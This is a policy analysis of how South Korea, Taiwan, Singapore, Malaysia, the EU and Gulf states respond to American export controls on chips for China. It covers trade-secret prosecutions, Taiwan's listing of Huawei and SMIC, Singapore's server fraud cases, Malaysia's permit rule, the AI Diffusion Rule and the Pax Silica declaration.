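South Korea is much tougher on people who take chip secrets to China. Companies that hold one of 76 "national core technologies" must meet strict security rules and get the industry ministry's approval to export the technology. The government also reviews foreign investment in these companies. The legislature strengthened these rules in January 2023 and again in December 2024. No international control list requires them, so South Korea was able to restrict exports, at least of know-how, on its own when it wanted to.

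Prosecutors have used these powers repeatedly against people accused of helping ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's main DRAM maker. In February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for leaking the company's DRAM technology to CXMT. That December, prosecutors charged ten more people, including former Samsung employees, over the leak of a more advanced DRAM process to CXMT. The two former Samsung employees whom police arrested in September 2024 worked with a different Chinese chipmaker, and the secrets in that case were reportedly worth $3.2 billion.

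A case involving machines comes closer to an export control prosecution. In 2023 a court jailed a former researcher at Semes, Samsung's toolmaking subsidiary, for stealing designs that the researcher's new company used to build cleaning machines and sell them to China. If Semes had sold the same machines to the same customers, South Korean prosecutors would probably have had no case.

These prosecutions mainly serve South Korean industry. They also serve the American aim by slowing Chinese memory makers, but Washington need not have asked for them. South Korea would almost certainly keep prosecuting leaks to CXMT even if the United States lost interest, because CXMT competes directly with Samsung and SK Hynix.

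South Korea supports limits on the transfer of chipmaking know-how to China, though mainly for commercial reasons, but probably only acquiesces in limits on the sale of finished chips and machines. Knowing how to make DRAM helps a Chinese company become a rival to Samsung, whereas selling DRAM to China earns Samsung money and may even delay that rival's growth.

### Taiwan before the listing

China claims Taiwan and threatens to take it by force, which gives Taiwan's government a military reason to care about China's chip industry that South Korea's government lacks. TSMC makes more than 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips. In 2021 Tsai Ing-wen, then president, called the industry a "silicon shield" that helped protect Taiwan from attack. Keeping the most advanced production out of China preserves that shield, so Taiwan has its own reason to do so, regardless of what Washington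 wants.

Some of Taiwan's restrictions are older than the American rules of October 2022. Its guidelines on investment in mainland China date from 2002. In June 2022 it changed its laws to strengthen protection of key technologies and to require many people who work with them to get approval before travelling to China, although Washington had already been restricting Huawei for three years by then.

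Taiwan's economics ministry responded to the October 2022 rules within a day. It said that the island's chip companies would obey domestic law and respect the rules of the countries where their customers were based. The South Korean and Dutch governments did not make a similar promise as quickly. But the ministry was describing what companies would do, and the foreign direct product rule already gave them little choice. The ministry signaled to the US that Taiwan's government would not interfere with the controls, without committing the government to block any exports under its own law.

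A document from the Control Yuan, the branch of Taiwan's government that investigates other officials, is more revealing. The Control Yuan looked into an October 2023 Bloomberg report that four Taiwanese companies were helping Huawei build chip plants in China. The investigators were concerned because chips go into precision weapons such as missiles while China's military threat to Taiwan is growing, and because the United States might retaliate if it came to believe that Taiwan was helping China's technology.

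Like the Dutch defence ministry's 2020 memo, the Control Yuan's report combines a security interest with fear of displeasing Washington. It shows that both were present in official thinking, but the Control Yuan does not decide export policy, so its report can't show which of them motivated the economics ministry.

### The listing of Huawei and SMIC

On 10 June 2025 the trade administration of Taiwan's economics ministry added 601 organisations to its list of restricted buyers, bringing the total to 10,844. Huawei and SMIC were among the additions and drew most of the attention. The ministry published the update on its website without publicity and issued a statement on 15 June only after Bloomberg noticed the two names, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan adds Huawei, SMIC to export control list* (2025).

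The statement cited "the prevention of arms proliferation and other national security considerations", as quoted in Business Recorder's *Taiwan adds Chinese tech champions to export control list*. The ministry called the update routine and did not mention the United States. It said it mainly consulted the lists of the UN Security Council and "friendly countries" (WorldECR's *Taiwan adds China’s Huawei and SMIC to its export control list* (2025)). The Security Council has not sanctioned Huawei or SMIC, but Washington put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 and SMIC in 2020, so the ministry very probably had the United States in mind.

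The Diplomat's *Silicon Statecraft Alignment* points out that the timing also fits American pressure. Taiwan was negotiating over the tariffs President Trump had announced, and his 90-day pause on them was about to end. TSMC was waiting to learn whether it would be penalized. Taiwan could have listed the two companies years earlier if its own assessment of them had been the only reason.

The listing still went further than Taiwan needed to keep TSMC out of trouble. It changed little for advanced chips, because BIS already required a licence to supply either company. But a Taiwanese exporter now needs permission to send a listed company anything at all. Suppose a firm in Taichung sells camera lenses with no American content to Huawei. American export controls didn't cover that sale, but the firm now has to apply to Taipei, and customs can stop the shipment if it doesn't. The Diplomat says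 circuit boards and even USB drives may now need a licence too.

Taipei also took on a political risk that South Korea has avoided. Before the June 2025 listing, a TSMC chip that ended up in a Huawei processor was a matter between TSMC and BIS. The Diplomat argues that it would now also count as a failure by Taiwan's government. The listing could also give Beijing grounds for a complaint at the World Trade Organization, though The Diplomat considers one unlikely.

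Only three months earlier, CSIS had found no ally that publicly named China's main chip companies in this way. The listing is fairly good evidence of support, with two reservations. First, the ministry may grant most of the licences that exporters of harmless goods request. Approving lenses and circuit boards would not undermine the control much, but approving chemicals or spare parts for SMIC's advanced plants would undermine it considerably. Second, the ministry has a strong reason to please Washington, which supplies most of Taiwan's weapons.

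### Whom Taiwan's prosecutors protect

Since 2004, Taiwan's export rules have covered unlisted goods that might have a dangerous use, and the trade administration holds information sessions to explain the rules to companies, according to WorldECR's *Taiwan adds 279 entities to export control list targeting arms proliferation*. But Taiwan's best-known chip prosecutions concern trade secrets, not unlicensed exports. In 2017 prosecutors charged a former TSMC engineer with passing information to Shanghai Huali, a Chinese chipmaker. That case could serve American aims as well as TSMC's, but more recent cases are hard to explain by concern about China.

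In August 2025 prosecutors charged three former TSMC employees under the National Security Act with stealing secrets of its 2-nanometre process, its most advanced. They sought prison terms of seven to 14 years. One of the three had moved to Tokyo Electron, a Japanese toolmaker that was hoping to sell TSMC more equipment. In December prosecutors also charged Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary with failing to prevent the theft. In November investigators had searched the homes of Lo Wei-jen, a former TSMC executive whom the company accused of taking secrets to Intel. Intel rejected the accusation.

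These cases show that Taiwan protects TSMC's secrets for its own reasons. Japan and the United States are the two countries whose support it would most want in a war. If Taiwan used its national security law mainly to satisfy Washington, it would hardly have gone after a former executive on his way to Intel, which the US government partly owned by then. Like the South Korean cases, these are much weaker evidence of what Taiwan's government thinks about selling goods to China.

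Engineers can also transfer know-how out of Taiwan without stealing files or shipping products. DSET, a Taiwanese research institute, reported in August 2024 that the Chinese company Bitmain had employed engineers in Taiwan who worked remotely on its AI chips. Taiwan has no general export control on services, according to CSIS. A Taiwanese engineer who helps Huawei solve a design problem over a video call may not need an export licence, even though her employer would need one to send Huawei a lens.

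### Two governments in similar positions

| Evidence | South Korea | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Own controls on chipmaking equipment | None beyond the international lists by March 2025, despite new legal powers | 12 categories restricted specifically for China |
| Named buyers | A list based on UN sanctions | Its own list, with Huawei and SMIC since June 2025 |
| Enforcement | Long prison sentences for leaking technology to Chinese companies | Trade secret cases involving Chinese, Japanese and American companies; customs checks on exports to listed buyers |
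| Stated reasons | Economic security and the protection of its industry | National security and the prevention of arms proliferation |

South Korea and Taiwan face similar American pressure, because both depend on the United States for their defence and have chipmakers that need American equipment. Yet Taiwan has restricted exports to named Chinese companies and South Korea has not. The difference probably comes partly from what each government wants, or from how much it fears Beijing. Taiwan has less to fear from adding an export rule, because its relations with China are already so bad that one more will hardly change them.

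Taiwan probably supports keeping advanced chip technology from Huawei and SMIC, although it seems to have put them on its export control list when it did because of American pressure. South Korea more likely acquiesces in the controls on high-bandwidth memory and equipment. If BIS dropped these controls, Taiwanese companies would still need Taipei's permission to supply Huawei. But under South Korean law as of March 2025, Samsung could resume selling high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers without any change to the country's export rules.

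## Singapore and Malaysia: action against the resale of AI chips

Singapore and Malaysia are not treaty allies of the United States, but they matter because traders ship controlled AI chips through both countries and data centres there, especially in Malaysia, run large numbers of them. The US government worries most about diversion, in which chips sold for a permitted use in Southeast Asia end up in China. A Chinese company can also rent computing time in Malaysia over the internet without importing the chips.

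Nvidia's sales figures overstate how many chips reach Singapore because the company bills many customers through the country. In February 2025 Tan See Leng, then second minister for trade and industry, told parliament that goods physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026), he said these goods went mainly to large companies and the government.

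### Singapore's position on foreign controls

Singapore "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries", the Ministry of Home Affairs writes in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). But the ministry expects companies to take such controls into account, and it objects to anyone using a connection with Singapore to get around them by fraud. The government has kept this position since signing the Pax Silica declaration, an American-led statement on AI supply chains.

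Given its high rank in the Peddling Peril Index, Singapore has the capacity to enforce American export controls but chooses not to. A trading hub has good reason for this, because if Singapore enforced American controls, Beijing could ask it to enforce Chinese ones too, such as the June 2026 ban on supplying certain Japanese organisations.

### The server prosecutions

Singapore's best-known case began with an anonymous tip-off about servers that might contain Nvidia chips. The home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said in March 2025 that the tip had not come from any country. Investigators found that the American companies Dell and Super Micro had supplied servers to firms in Singapore, which exported them to Malaysia. The authorities thought the servers most likely contained items subject to American export controls.

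| Date | Defendants | Charges |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Alan Wei, Aaron Woon and Li Ming | Fraud by false representation |
| April 2026 | Jenny Lim | Fraud |
| July 2026 | Three Aperia Group companies and Luxuriate Your Life | False representation |
| July 2026 | Wei, Woon, Li and Lim | Further charges, including money laundering for all but Li |
| November 2026 | Shi Bingzhe | 41 charges over the purchase of 917 servers |

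Wei, Lim and Woon were Aperia's chief executive, finance chief and head of sales. Prosecutors allege that between November 2023 and February 2025 they conspired to tell Dell, Super Micro and the Taiwanese company Asus that an Aperia company would be the servers' end user. Li allegedly told Super Micro that Luxuriate Your Life would keep its servers and lease them out, as Chua (2026) reported in *Nvidia chips case*.

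*Nvidia chips case* (Alkhatib, 2026) reports that Wei allegedly spent more than S$38 million of criminal proceeds on a house. Police have blocked the sale of a bungalow valued at about S$55 million and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts. Shi held senior posts at two companies that bought the 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions. Police say he had reason to believe that the servers were the proceeds of Aperia's fraud. Each of his charges carries up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to S$500,000, or both.

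Prosecutors had charged five people and six companies by 13 November 2026, more than 20 months after the first charges, and were still adding defendants.

### Why the charge is fraud

The main offence in the reported charges is fraud by false representation under Singapore's Penal Code, allegedly committed against the suppliers. None of the reported charges is for breaking an export control. Prosecutors therefore don't have to prove that the servers reached China, and a conviction would not establish that they did.

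Suppose a trader in Singapore wants to buy a server for a Chinese customer. Telling Dell that the server is for the trader's own data centre would be fraud. If the trader names the real customer, Dell turns down the order because it has no American licence for the sale. If a less careful supplier accepted that order, American prosecutors might have a case, but Singapore's would have no fraud to charge.

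Singapore has its own reasons to punish dishonest traders. It wants suppliers to trust companies based there and, in Tan's words, has a national interest in securing "access to leading-edge technology", which Washington could cut off. Nothing in the fraud charge suggests that the government wants to keep AI chips out of China. If the United States dropped its controls, buyers would have little reason to lie about the end user, and most such cases would disappear.

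The prosecutions are therefore good evidence that Singapore will act against deception, but weak evidence that it supports the American restriction. They are serious, since fraud carries a sentence of up to 20 years. American pressure may have affected their timing. In January 2025, a month before the first charges, US lawmakers singled out Singapore in a letter that called for strict licensing requirements for exports to countries unwilling to crack down on shipments to China.

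### Megaspeed

Police have made less progress with Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia customer. In February 2025 the police and customs began investigating whether it and other companies had made false declarations when buying servers. These servers also passed through Singapore to Malaysia, and investigators wanted to know whether they had then gone to an undeclared destination.

American officials say their inquiry into Megaspeed began in 2024, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Singapore says it learned of their interest only on 24 June 2025, when BIS inspected Megaspeed's operations. If both accounts are right, Singapore did not open its own investigation in response to an American request about Megaspeed, although it may have been responding to general pressure.

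After that, Singapore asked the United States for help. Its police wanted information about Super Micro, which had cooperated only to a limited extent. They raised this with American officials in July 2025 and several times from September, but say they have received little. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs had an interest in publicising this in November 2026, when both governments faced questions about why nobody had acted sooner, but the claim is specific and Washington could have contradicted it.

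In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence to charge Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for knowingly providing inaccurate information about her role, returned her passport and barred her from re-entering Singapore.

BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November (Revell, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*, 2026). It also added six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and applied a presumption of denial to all seven. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred, according to a blog post that quotes the rule (Bot Mutiny, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026). The next day Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said Singapore would continue its own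 investigation (AsiaOne, *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting*, 2026). The investigation covers the company and six people, none of whom has been in Singapore since it began.

On 8 December American prosecutors announced charges against Shuwei Shao, the head of a Chinese electronics company. They allege that he conspired to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China and that he worked with Megaspeed (CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* (2026)). The indictment also names two former Super Micro officials, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026). Unlike the defendants in Singapore, all three face a charge of conspiring to violate export control law.

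Megaspeed is not a defendant and denies wrongdoing. It says it cooperated with American inspections, and it has hired an American law firm to count its chips and check its compliance (CNA, *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*, 2026).

The decision to let Alice Huang leave is a poor guide to how much Singapore wanted a conviction, though it could look lenient to American critics. Some of the evidence was in the United States, and prosecutors who lack evidence should not bring charges.

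### Malaysia's permit rule

Malaysia's formal rules went further than Singapore's. On 14 July 2025 its trade ministry announced that anyone exporting high-performance AI chips of American origin, or moving them through Malaysia, would need a permit under the Strategic Trade Act 2010. The ministry relied on the law's catch-all clause, which covers goods that are not on the control list. A company must notify the authorities at least 30 days ahead if it knows or has reason to suspect that someone will misuse the goods. Ten days before the announcement, Bloomberg had reported that Washington was drafting limits on AI chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand.

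The words "of American origin" suggest that Malaysia was responding to the United States. A government worried about what the chips could do would more likely define them by performance, as Japan did, and include Chinese chips. Malaysia may also have chosen the wording for convenience, since most such chips are American designs.

The ministry does not appear to have announced any penalty under the rule. This is weak evidence that it is reluctant to enforce the rule, because a smuggler would not apply for a permit and officials would have to find the shipment some other way. The rule also covers only chips that leave Malaysia or pass through it, so officials would learn little from permit applications about which companies had imported chips and whether those chips were still in the country.

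### The American rule on remote access

The permit rule does not cover chips that stay in Malaysia but that Chinese customers use. The *New York Times* reported that Speedmatrix, one of the seven companies BIS later listed, had operated Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba in a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore (Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*).

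BIS tried to close this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS (2026)). A supplier anywhere in the world now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or have a parent company based there. The same applies to Macau and other countries under American arms embargoes.

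BIS set the threshold at a combined total processing performance of 12 million. An Nvidia H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

BIS adds together data centres that share work over a network. An operator with two separate sites, each using 500 H200s to serve Chinese customers, would be at 7.9 million per site, below the threshold. If it linked the sites to share work, the total would be 15.8 million and the licence requirement would apply.

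The rule also covers changes of use. If a Malaysian company buys chips for local customers and later rents them to Chinese ones above the threshold, it needs a licence even though the original sale was legal. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies at this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing access to future exports. BIS made claims about the legality of such arrangements before the rule, and Morrison Foerster calls those claims contestable.

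The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt, though their suppliers must report the shipments. A Malaysian data-centre company may therefore have to wait for a licence while a nearby American competitor gets the same chips without one.

### How Malaysia and its data centres responded

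Malaysia has a lot of money at stake. It attracted RM123.5 billion of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*), and some of the projects depend on Chinese demand. Bankers said about half of the financing deals for planned data centres had stalled even before BIS issued the rule (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*).

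Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that data centres should comply with the American restrictions (AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026)). He also asked Washington to explain how the rule applied to services for third parties and said Malaysia was investigating alleged re-exports (The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026)). His ministry planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects, but only after Washington officially communicated its requirements (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026)).

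On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American companies but rejected restrictions on investors from elsewhere (The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026)). He was objecting to the core of the policy, because the new licensing burden falls mostly on companies from outside the United States. His objection may have little practical effect, since BIS can refuse to license the chips whether or not Anwar agrees.

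Malaysia also wants to keep buying from both the United States and China. According to a headline in Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), Malaysia is building two separate national AI systems, one with American technology and the other with Chinese. If that is right, the government is preparing in case either supplier cuts it off. A country can do this and still enforce American rules on American chips, but it would be an odd choice for a government that shared the American aim of holding back Chinese AI.

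Zafrul Aziz, who was Malaysia's trade minister when the permit rule came in, said on 9 December that the American licensing rules would probably have little short-term effect, though he too wanted more clarity (Malaysiakini's *US licensing rules for Nvidia chips unlikely to affect Malaysia* (2026)). Singapore's ministers seem to have said less about the American rules, which fits their position that companies must deal with foreign controls themselves.

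Malaysia probably acquiesces in the American controls. It introduced its permit when Washington was threatening to act, limited the permit to American chips, and objected when the restrictions threatened investment from other countries. Its officials may still sincerely want to stop illegal re-exports, which damage the country's standing with American suppliers.

Johari told parliament on 1 December that officials were struggling to enforce the new rules because they lacked proper records of who had bought the chips. He asked the United States for the importers' names, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). The request is reasonable, because American suppliers know their customers. But Malaysia approves the data-centre projects itself, so it could probably make their operators report which chips they hold and whom they serve. Doing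 so without waiting for the American list would be better evidence of its commitment than the permit rule.

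## The AI Diffusion Rule and the Pax Silica declaration

The November 2026 rule that Malaysian officials were struggling to enforce also repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, in which BIS had sorted countries by how freely they could buy American AI chips. Governments in the less favoured groups had complained about the sorting, while the favoured ones had said little. In December 2025 the State Department tried a gentler approach with Pax Silica, a declaration on supply chains that governments could choose to sign.

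### Three groups of countries

BIS issued the Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The rule started from a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, according to a briefing by the law firm Kelley Drye, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. How it treated a buyer then depended mainly on which group the buyer's country was in.

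| Group | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan | No national cap, and no licence for most purchases |
| Second | Most of the world, including 17 EU members, India, Israel, Malaysia, Singapore, Switzerland and the Gulf states | Licences up to a national cap |
| Third | Countries under American arms embargoes, such as China, Russia and North Korea | Presumption of denial |

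BIS set the cap for each country in the second group at a total processing performance of 790 million for 2025 to 2027. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit was roughly

790,000,000 / 15,800 = 50,000 chips

A government could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington to align its export controls and technology security with American policy. Orders of up to about 1,700 such chips a year per buyer did not count towards the cap. A company that met strict security standards could apply for a much larger allowance of its own, rising to about 320,000 chips per country by the end of 2027.

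Companies from the first group could get a single approval to build data centres in much of the world, but they had to keep at least 75 per cent of their AI computing power in the United States and other first-group countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any one second-group country. The rule also controlled the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed models. CSIS notes that the United States had not controlled model weights before.

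The rule treated members of the European Union differently. A cloud company from Munich could have bought as many chips as it liked for a data centre in Bavaria, but it would generally have needed either special approval or a share of Poland's allowance to put the same chips in Warsaw.

### Complaints from the second group

The European Commission objected on the day BIS issued the rule. In a joint statement, commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said they were concerned about restrictions on some member states and their companies. They argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and should be able to buy American chips without limits. Polish ministers also protested. Swiss officials raised the matter with Washington, and an electronics industry association in India warned about the effect on large data centres. Israel had particular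 reason to feel slighted because it is a close military partner of the United States and hosts one of Nvidia's main research centres.

These complaints are poor evidence of opposition to the controls on China. The commissioners wanted the United States to treat all EU members as trusted partners. They did not ask it to allow more chip sales to China. A government could want strict limits on China and still be angry that the rule capped chip exports to Poland but not to Germany.

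Complaining also carried little risk, because the Biden administration had only a week left in office, and a protest might influence its successor. The commissioners said they looked forward to working with the next administration. An ally that stays silent about a rule backed by a president with four years left would risk much more by objecting.

### The silence of the favoured 18

The 18 governments in the first group said much less. Officials in South Korea and Taiwan pointed out that their countries were exempt, but that didn't show whether they thought the rule was good.

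A government that approved of the ranking had no reason to complain, and neither did one that disliked it but was pleased with its own place. If both were equally likely to keep quiet, silence is no evidence of which view a government held. Rogowsky describes the 18 countries as American intelligence and security partners, so several may also have seen their place as recognition of an existing relationship and given little thought to the rest of the rule.

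Ten of the 18 countries belonged to the EU and could let the Commission object for them. The Dutch government, for instance, may have fully agreed with the joint statement and seen no need to repeat it. Or it may have been content to let the Commission defend Poland while Dutch companies bought chips without a cap.

A government could have shown its real view of the rule by saying something against its own interest. If Germany had offered to give up its exemption unless Poland got one, it would have shown that it disliked the ranking itself. A government that approved of the rule could have asked Washington to keep it when the Trump administration reviewed it. No such offer or request seems to have become public.

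### The withdrawal in May 2025

Companies never had to follow the rule's main requirements. It took effect in January 2025, but Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025) gives 15 May as the compliance date. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officials to ignore it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

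BIS said that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status. The second objection was close to the Commission's complaint, so foreign protests may have had some effect. But Nvidia and Microsoft had lobbied against the rule too, and Nvidia welcomed the change of policy. President Trump was also in Saudi Arabia that day, at the start of a tour on which he planned to announce large chip deals.

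Rogowsky dates the replacement of the Diffusion Rule to July 2025, when the White House published a plan to export American AI technology to countries that joined its alliance. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not remove the regulations until 16 months later, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), where it noted that the rule "has never been enforced". No government had to decide whether to help enforce it, so governments' statements are almost the only evidence of their views.

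### What Pax Silica's signatories promise

The State Department launched Pax Silica at a summit in Washington on 12 December 2025. The full text of the declaration, which fits on a page or two, appears in the Australian Department of Industry's *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025).

| Subject | What signatories promise |
|---|---|
| Supply chains | To "encourage efforts to partner" in areas from minerals and energy to chips and AI models |
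| Dependence | To reduce excessive dependence and find reliable suppliers |
| Access | To "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology |
| Unfair trade | To take complementary action "as appropriate" against non-market policies |
| Investment | To cooperate on investment security |
| Networks | To seek to build trusted information networks, including data centres |

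The *Pax Silica Declaration* mentions neither export controls nor China. In the closest passage, signatories recognise that "cooperation on the enforcement of our respective policies" is important for keeping sensitive technology safe. The word "respective" leaves each government to decide what its policy is. If South Korea has no control of its own on etching tools, it has nothing to enforce and can sign in good faith. A copy of the declaration on a Lithuanian government website promises to enhance investment security instead of cooperating on it, but adds nothing about exports.

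The European Commission confirmed that the declaration is not legally binding, according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, citing Euronews. *Pax Silica*, by the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, says the declaration is mainly a signal to the rest of the world and introduces no new chip policies.

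Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of the initiative, has described it in stronger terms. In the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica*, he calls it an "economic security coalition" and says that security is inseparable from a technological edge. Other governments have signed the declaration, but that doesn't mean they endorse his description.

### Who signed

Seven countries signed at the first summit, and the total had reached 25 by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) by ITIF, a Washington think tank. The table lists the main additions.

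| Date | Signatories |
|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United States |
| January 2026 | Qatar, United Arab Emirates |
| February 2026 | India |
| By June 2026 | Finland, Norway, Philippines, Sweden |
| June 2026 | Netherlands, Germany and the European Commission for the EU; also, according to Helberg, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama |

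Some early reports confused attending the December summit with signing the declaration. A briefing note from Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT, listed the Netherlands among the governments attending. Five days after the summit, *The Netherlands joins US-led push to secure AI and chip supply chains* (van Gerven, 2025) reported that the country had joined. But it was a "non-signing partner", according to Tom's Hardware's *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win*, and did not sign until six months later.

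Signing the Pax Silica declaration is a poor indicator of whether a government restricts exports to China. Tom's Hardware reported in June 2026 that Taiwan had been invited to sign but had not officially done so, although it had put Huawei and SMIC on its own list of restricted buyers a year earlier. Taiwan's unusual diplomatic status may explain why it had not signed. Panama did sign, but it makes no chipmaking equipment, so it gave up nothing by joining.

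The EU's signature also hides disagreement among its members. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the declaration as a way to strengthen supply chains and contribute to Europe's technological sovereignty. But according to the Euronews report that Tao cites, France described the initiative as an attempt to "colonize Europe". The Commission's signature is therefore not evidence of what the French government wants.

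Israel, Singapore, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), all in the second group under the Diffusion Rule, signed the Pax Silica declaration within about ten weeks of its launch. Bhandari had expected India to join eventually, but not so quickly (*India Signs the Pax Silica*, 2026). These governments had recently learned how easily Washington could cap their chip purchases, so they had good reason to sign a text that offered access to "trusted partners", whatever they thought of American policy towards China.

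### The Dutch signature of June 2026

The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed the declaration in Washington on 23 June 2026. The government said that membership would make its supply chains more resilient and help the country keep its leading role in the chip industry (Government of the Netherlands, *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance and boosts cooperation on AI*, 2026). That same week, it was lobbying Washington against the MATCH Act (Gore-Langton, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*, 2026).

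The two actions are consistent. The Dutch government had told parliament that it valued cooperation with partners but opposed the bill's extraterritorial effect, because every country is responsible for its own laws. A declaration about enforcing "our respective policies" fits that principle. Like Thatcher in 1982, Sjoerdsma endorsed the American aim but rejected the method. He told reporters that the two countries shared the goal of keeping sensitive technology out of dangerous hands, according to Tom's Hardware.

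It is harder to say why Sjoerdsma signed when he did. The Netherlands had a caretaker cabinet at the time of the first summit, which may fully explain the delay. But by June the MATCH Act was before Congress, and signing was an easy way to show goodwill while asking for changes to the bill. On the same trip, Sjoerdsma met the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, and discussed the dispute over ASML's exports. He could have signed out of conviction, to improve his negotiating position, or for both reasons.

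His objections are better evidence of the Dutch position than his signature. Signing pleased Washington and required no change in Dutch law, so almost any Dutch government might have done it. Criticising a bill with support from both American parties risked annoying the people he was trying to persuade, and he is unlikely to have done that unless the Netherlands seriously disagreed with the method. The signature still makes it less likely that the Dutch were turning away from cooperation with the United States altogether. But it did not soften their position on the bill, since the cabinet was still publicly criticising it on 26 November, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet over Match Act* (2026).

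### Chips in return for security promises

The United States asked more of the Gulf states and had more to offer them. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have needed American licences for advanced AI chips since October 2023. On 15 May 2025, two days after BIS withdrew the Diffusion Rule, Trump announced plans in Abu Dhabi for an AI campus with five gigawatts of power. The UAE agreed to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the country import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. That annual limit was ten times the basic national cap that the Diffusion Rule would have set for a three-year period.

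Chip deliveries lagged behind the announcements. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised sales to two state-backed companies, G42 of the UAE and Humain of Saudi Arabia. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips if it met security and reporting requirements. Releasing chips in batches lets BIS check what happened to the first batch before it licenses another.

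Breaking these promises would have clear consequences, unlike breaking those in Pax Silica. If G42 passed chips to a Chinese company, BIS could refuse its next application. The Gulf agreements are therefore deeper cooperation in Downs and colleagues' sense, but they are not better evidence of support. A government that guards chips because it wants more of them is acquiescing, and it would have less reason to be careful if the supply stopped or if China could offer something as good. Years of clean inspections would show that the UAE was a reliable customer, but not what it thought about Chinese access to AI.

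The EU has made a similar but looser bargain. In a joint statement on trade in August 2025, it said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and planned to adopt security requirements in line with those of the United States, to stop technology leaking to "destinations of concern". The statement is no more binding than Pax Silica, but it comes much closer to a promise about export controls. The Commission had asked for chips without limits in January, but seven months later, under pressure from American tariffs, it accepted conditions.

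### Signing a text that binds no one

Even a non-binding signature can hurt a country if it annoys China. On 15 November 2026 ten members of Pax Silica, including Japan, South Korea and Singapore, signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration. China's foreign ministry responded the next day that countries should not form closed and exclusive circles in AI, according to 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026). South Korea and Singapore have both tried to avoid taking sides, so their signatures are weak evidence that they want closer technology ties with Washington, but hardly any evidence that they would refuse to sell a particular machine or chip to a Chinese buyer.

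The San Francisco text is somewhat more specific than the first. The Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that its definition of sensitive technologies includes manufacturing capabilities and know-how whose transfer could give hostile actors a military advantage. The text also calls for stronger enforcement of national policies and proposes five working groups, including one on security. But it contains no common control list, and Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that it creates no trade bans or treaty obligations.

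The working groups could eventually produce better evidence. If the security group proposed that every member control exports of the same etching tools, South Korea would have to agree, refuse or stall, and observers could compare its response with the declaration it had signed. Until then, a government can belong to Pax Silica without changing any of its licensing decisions.

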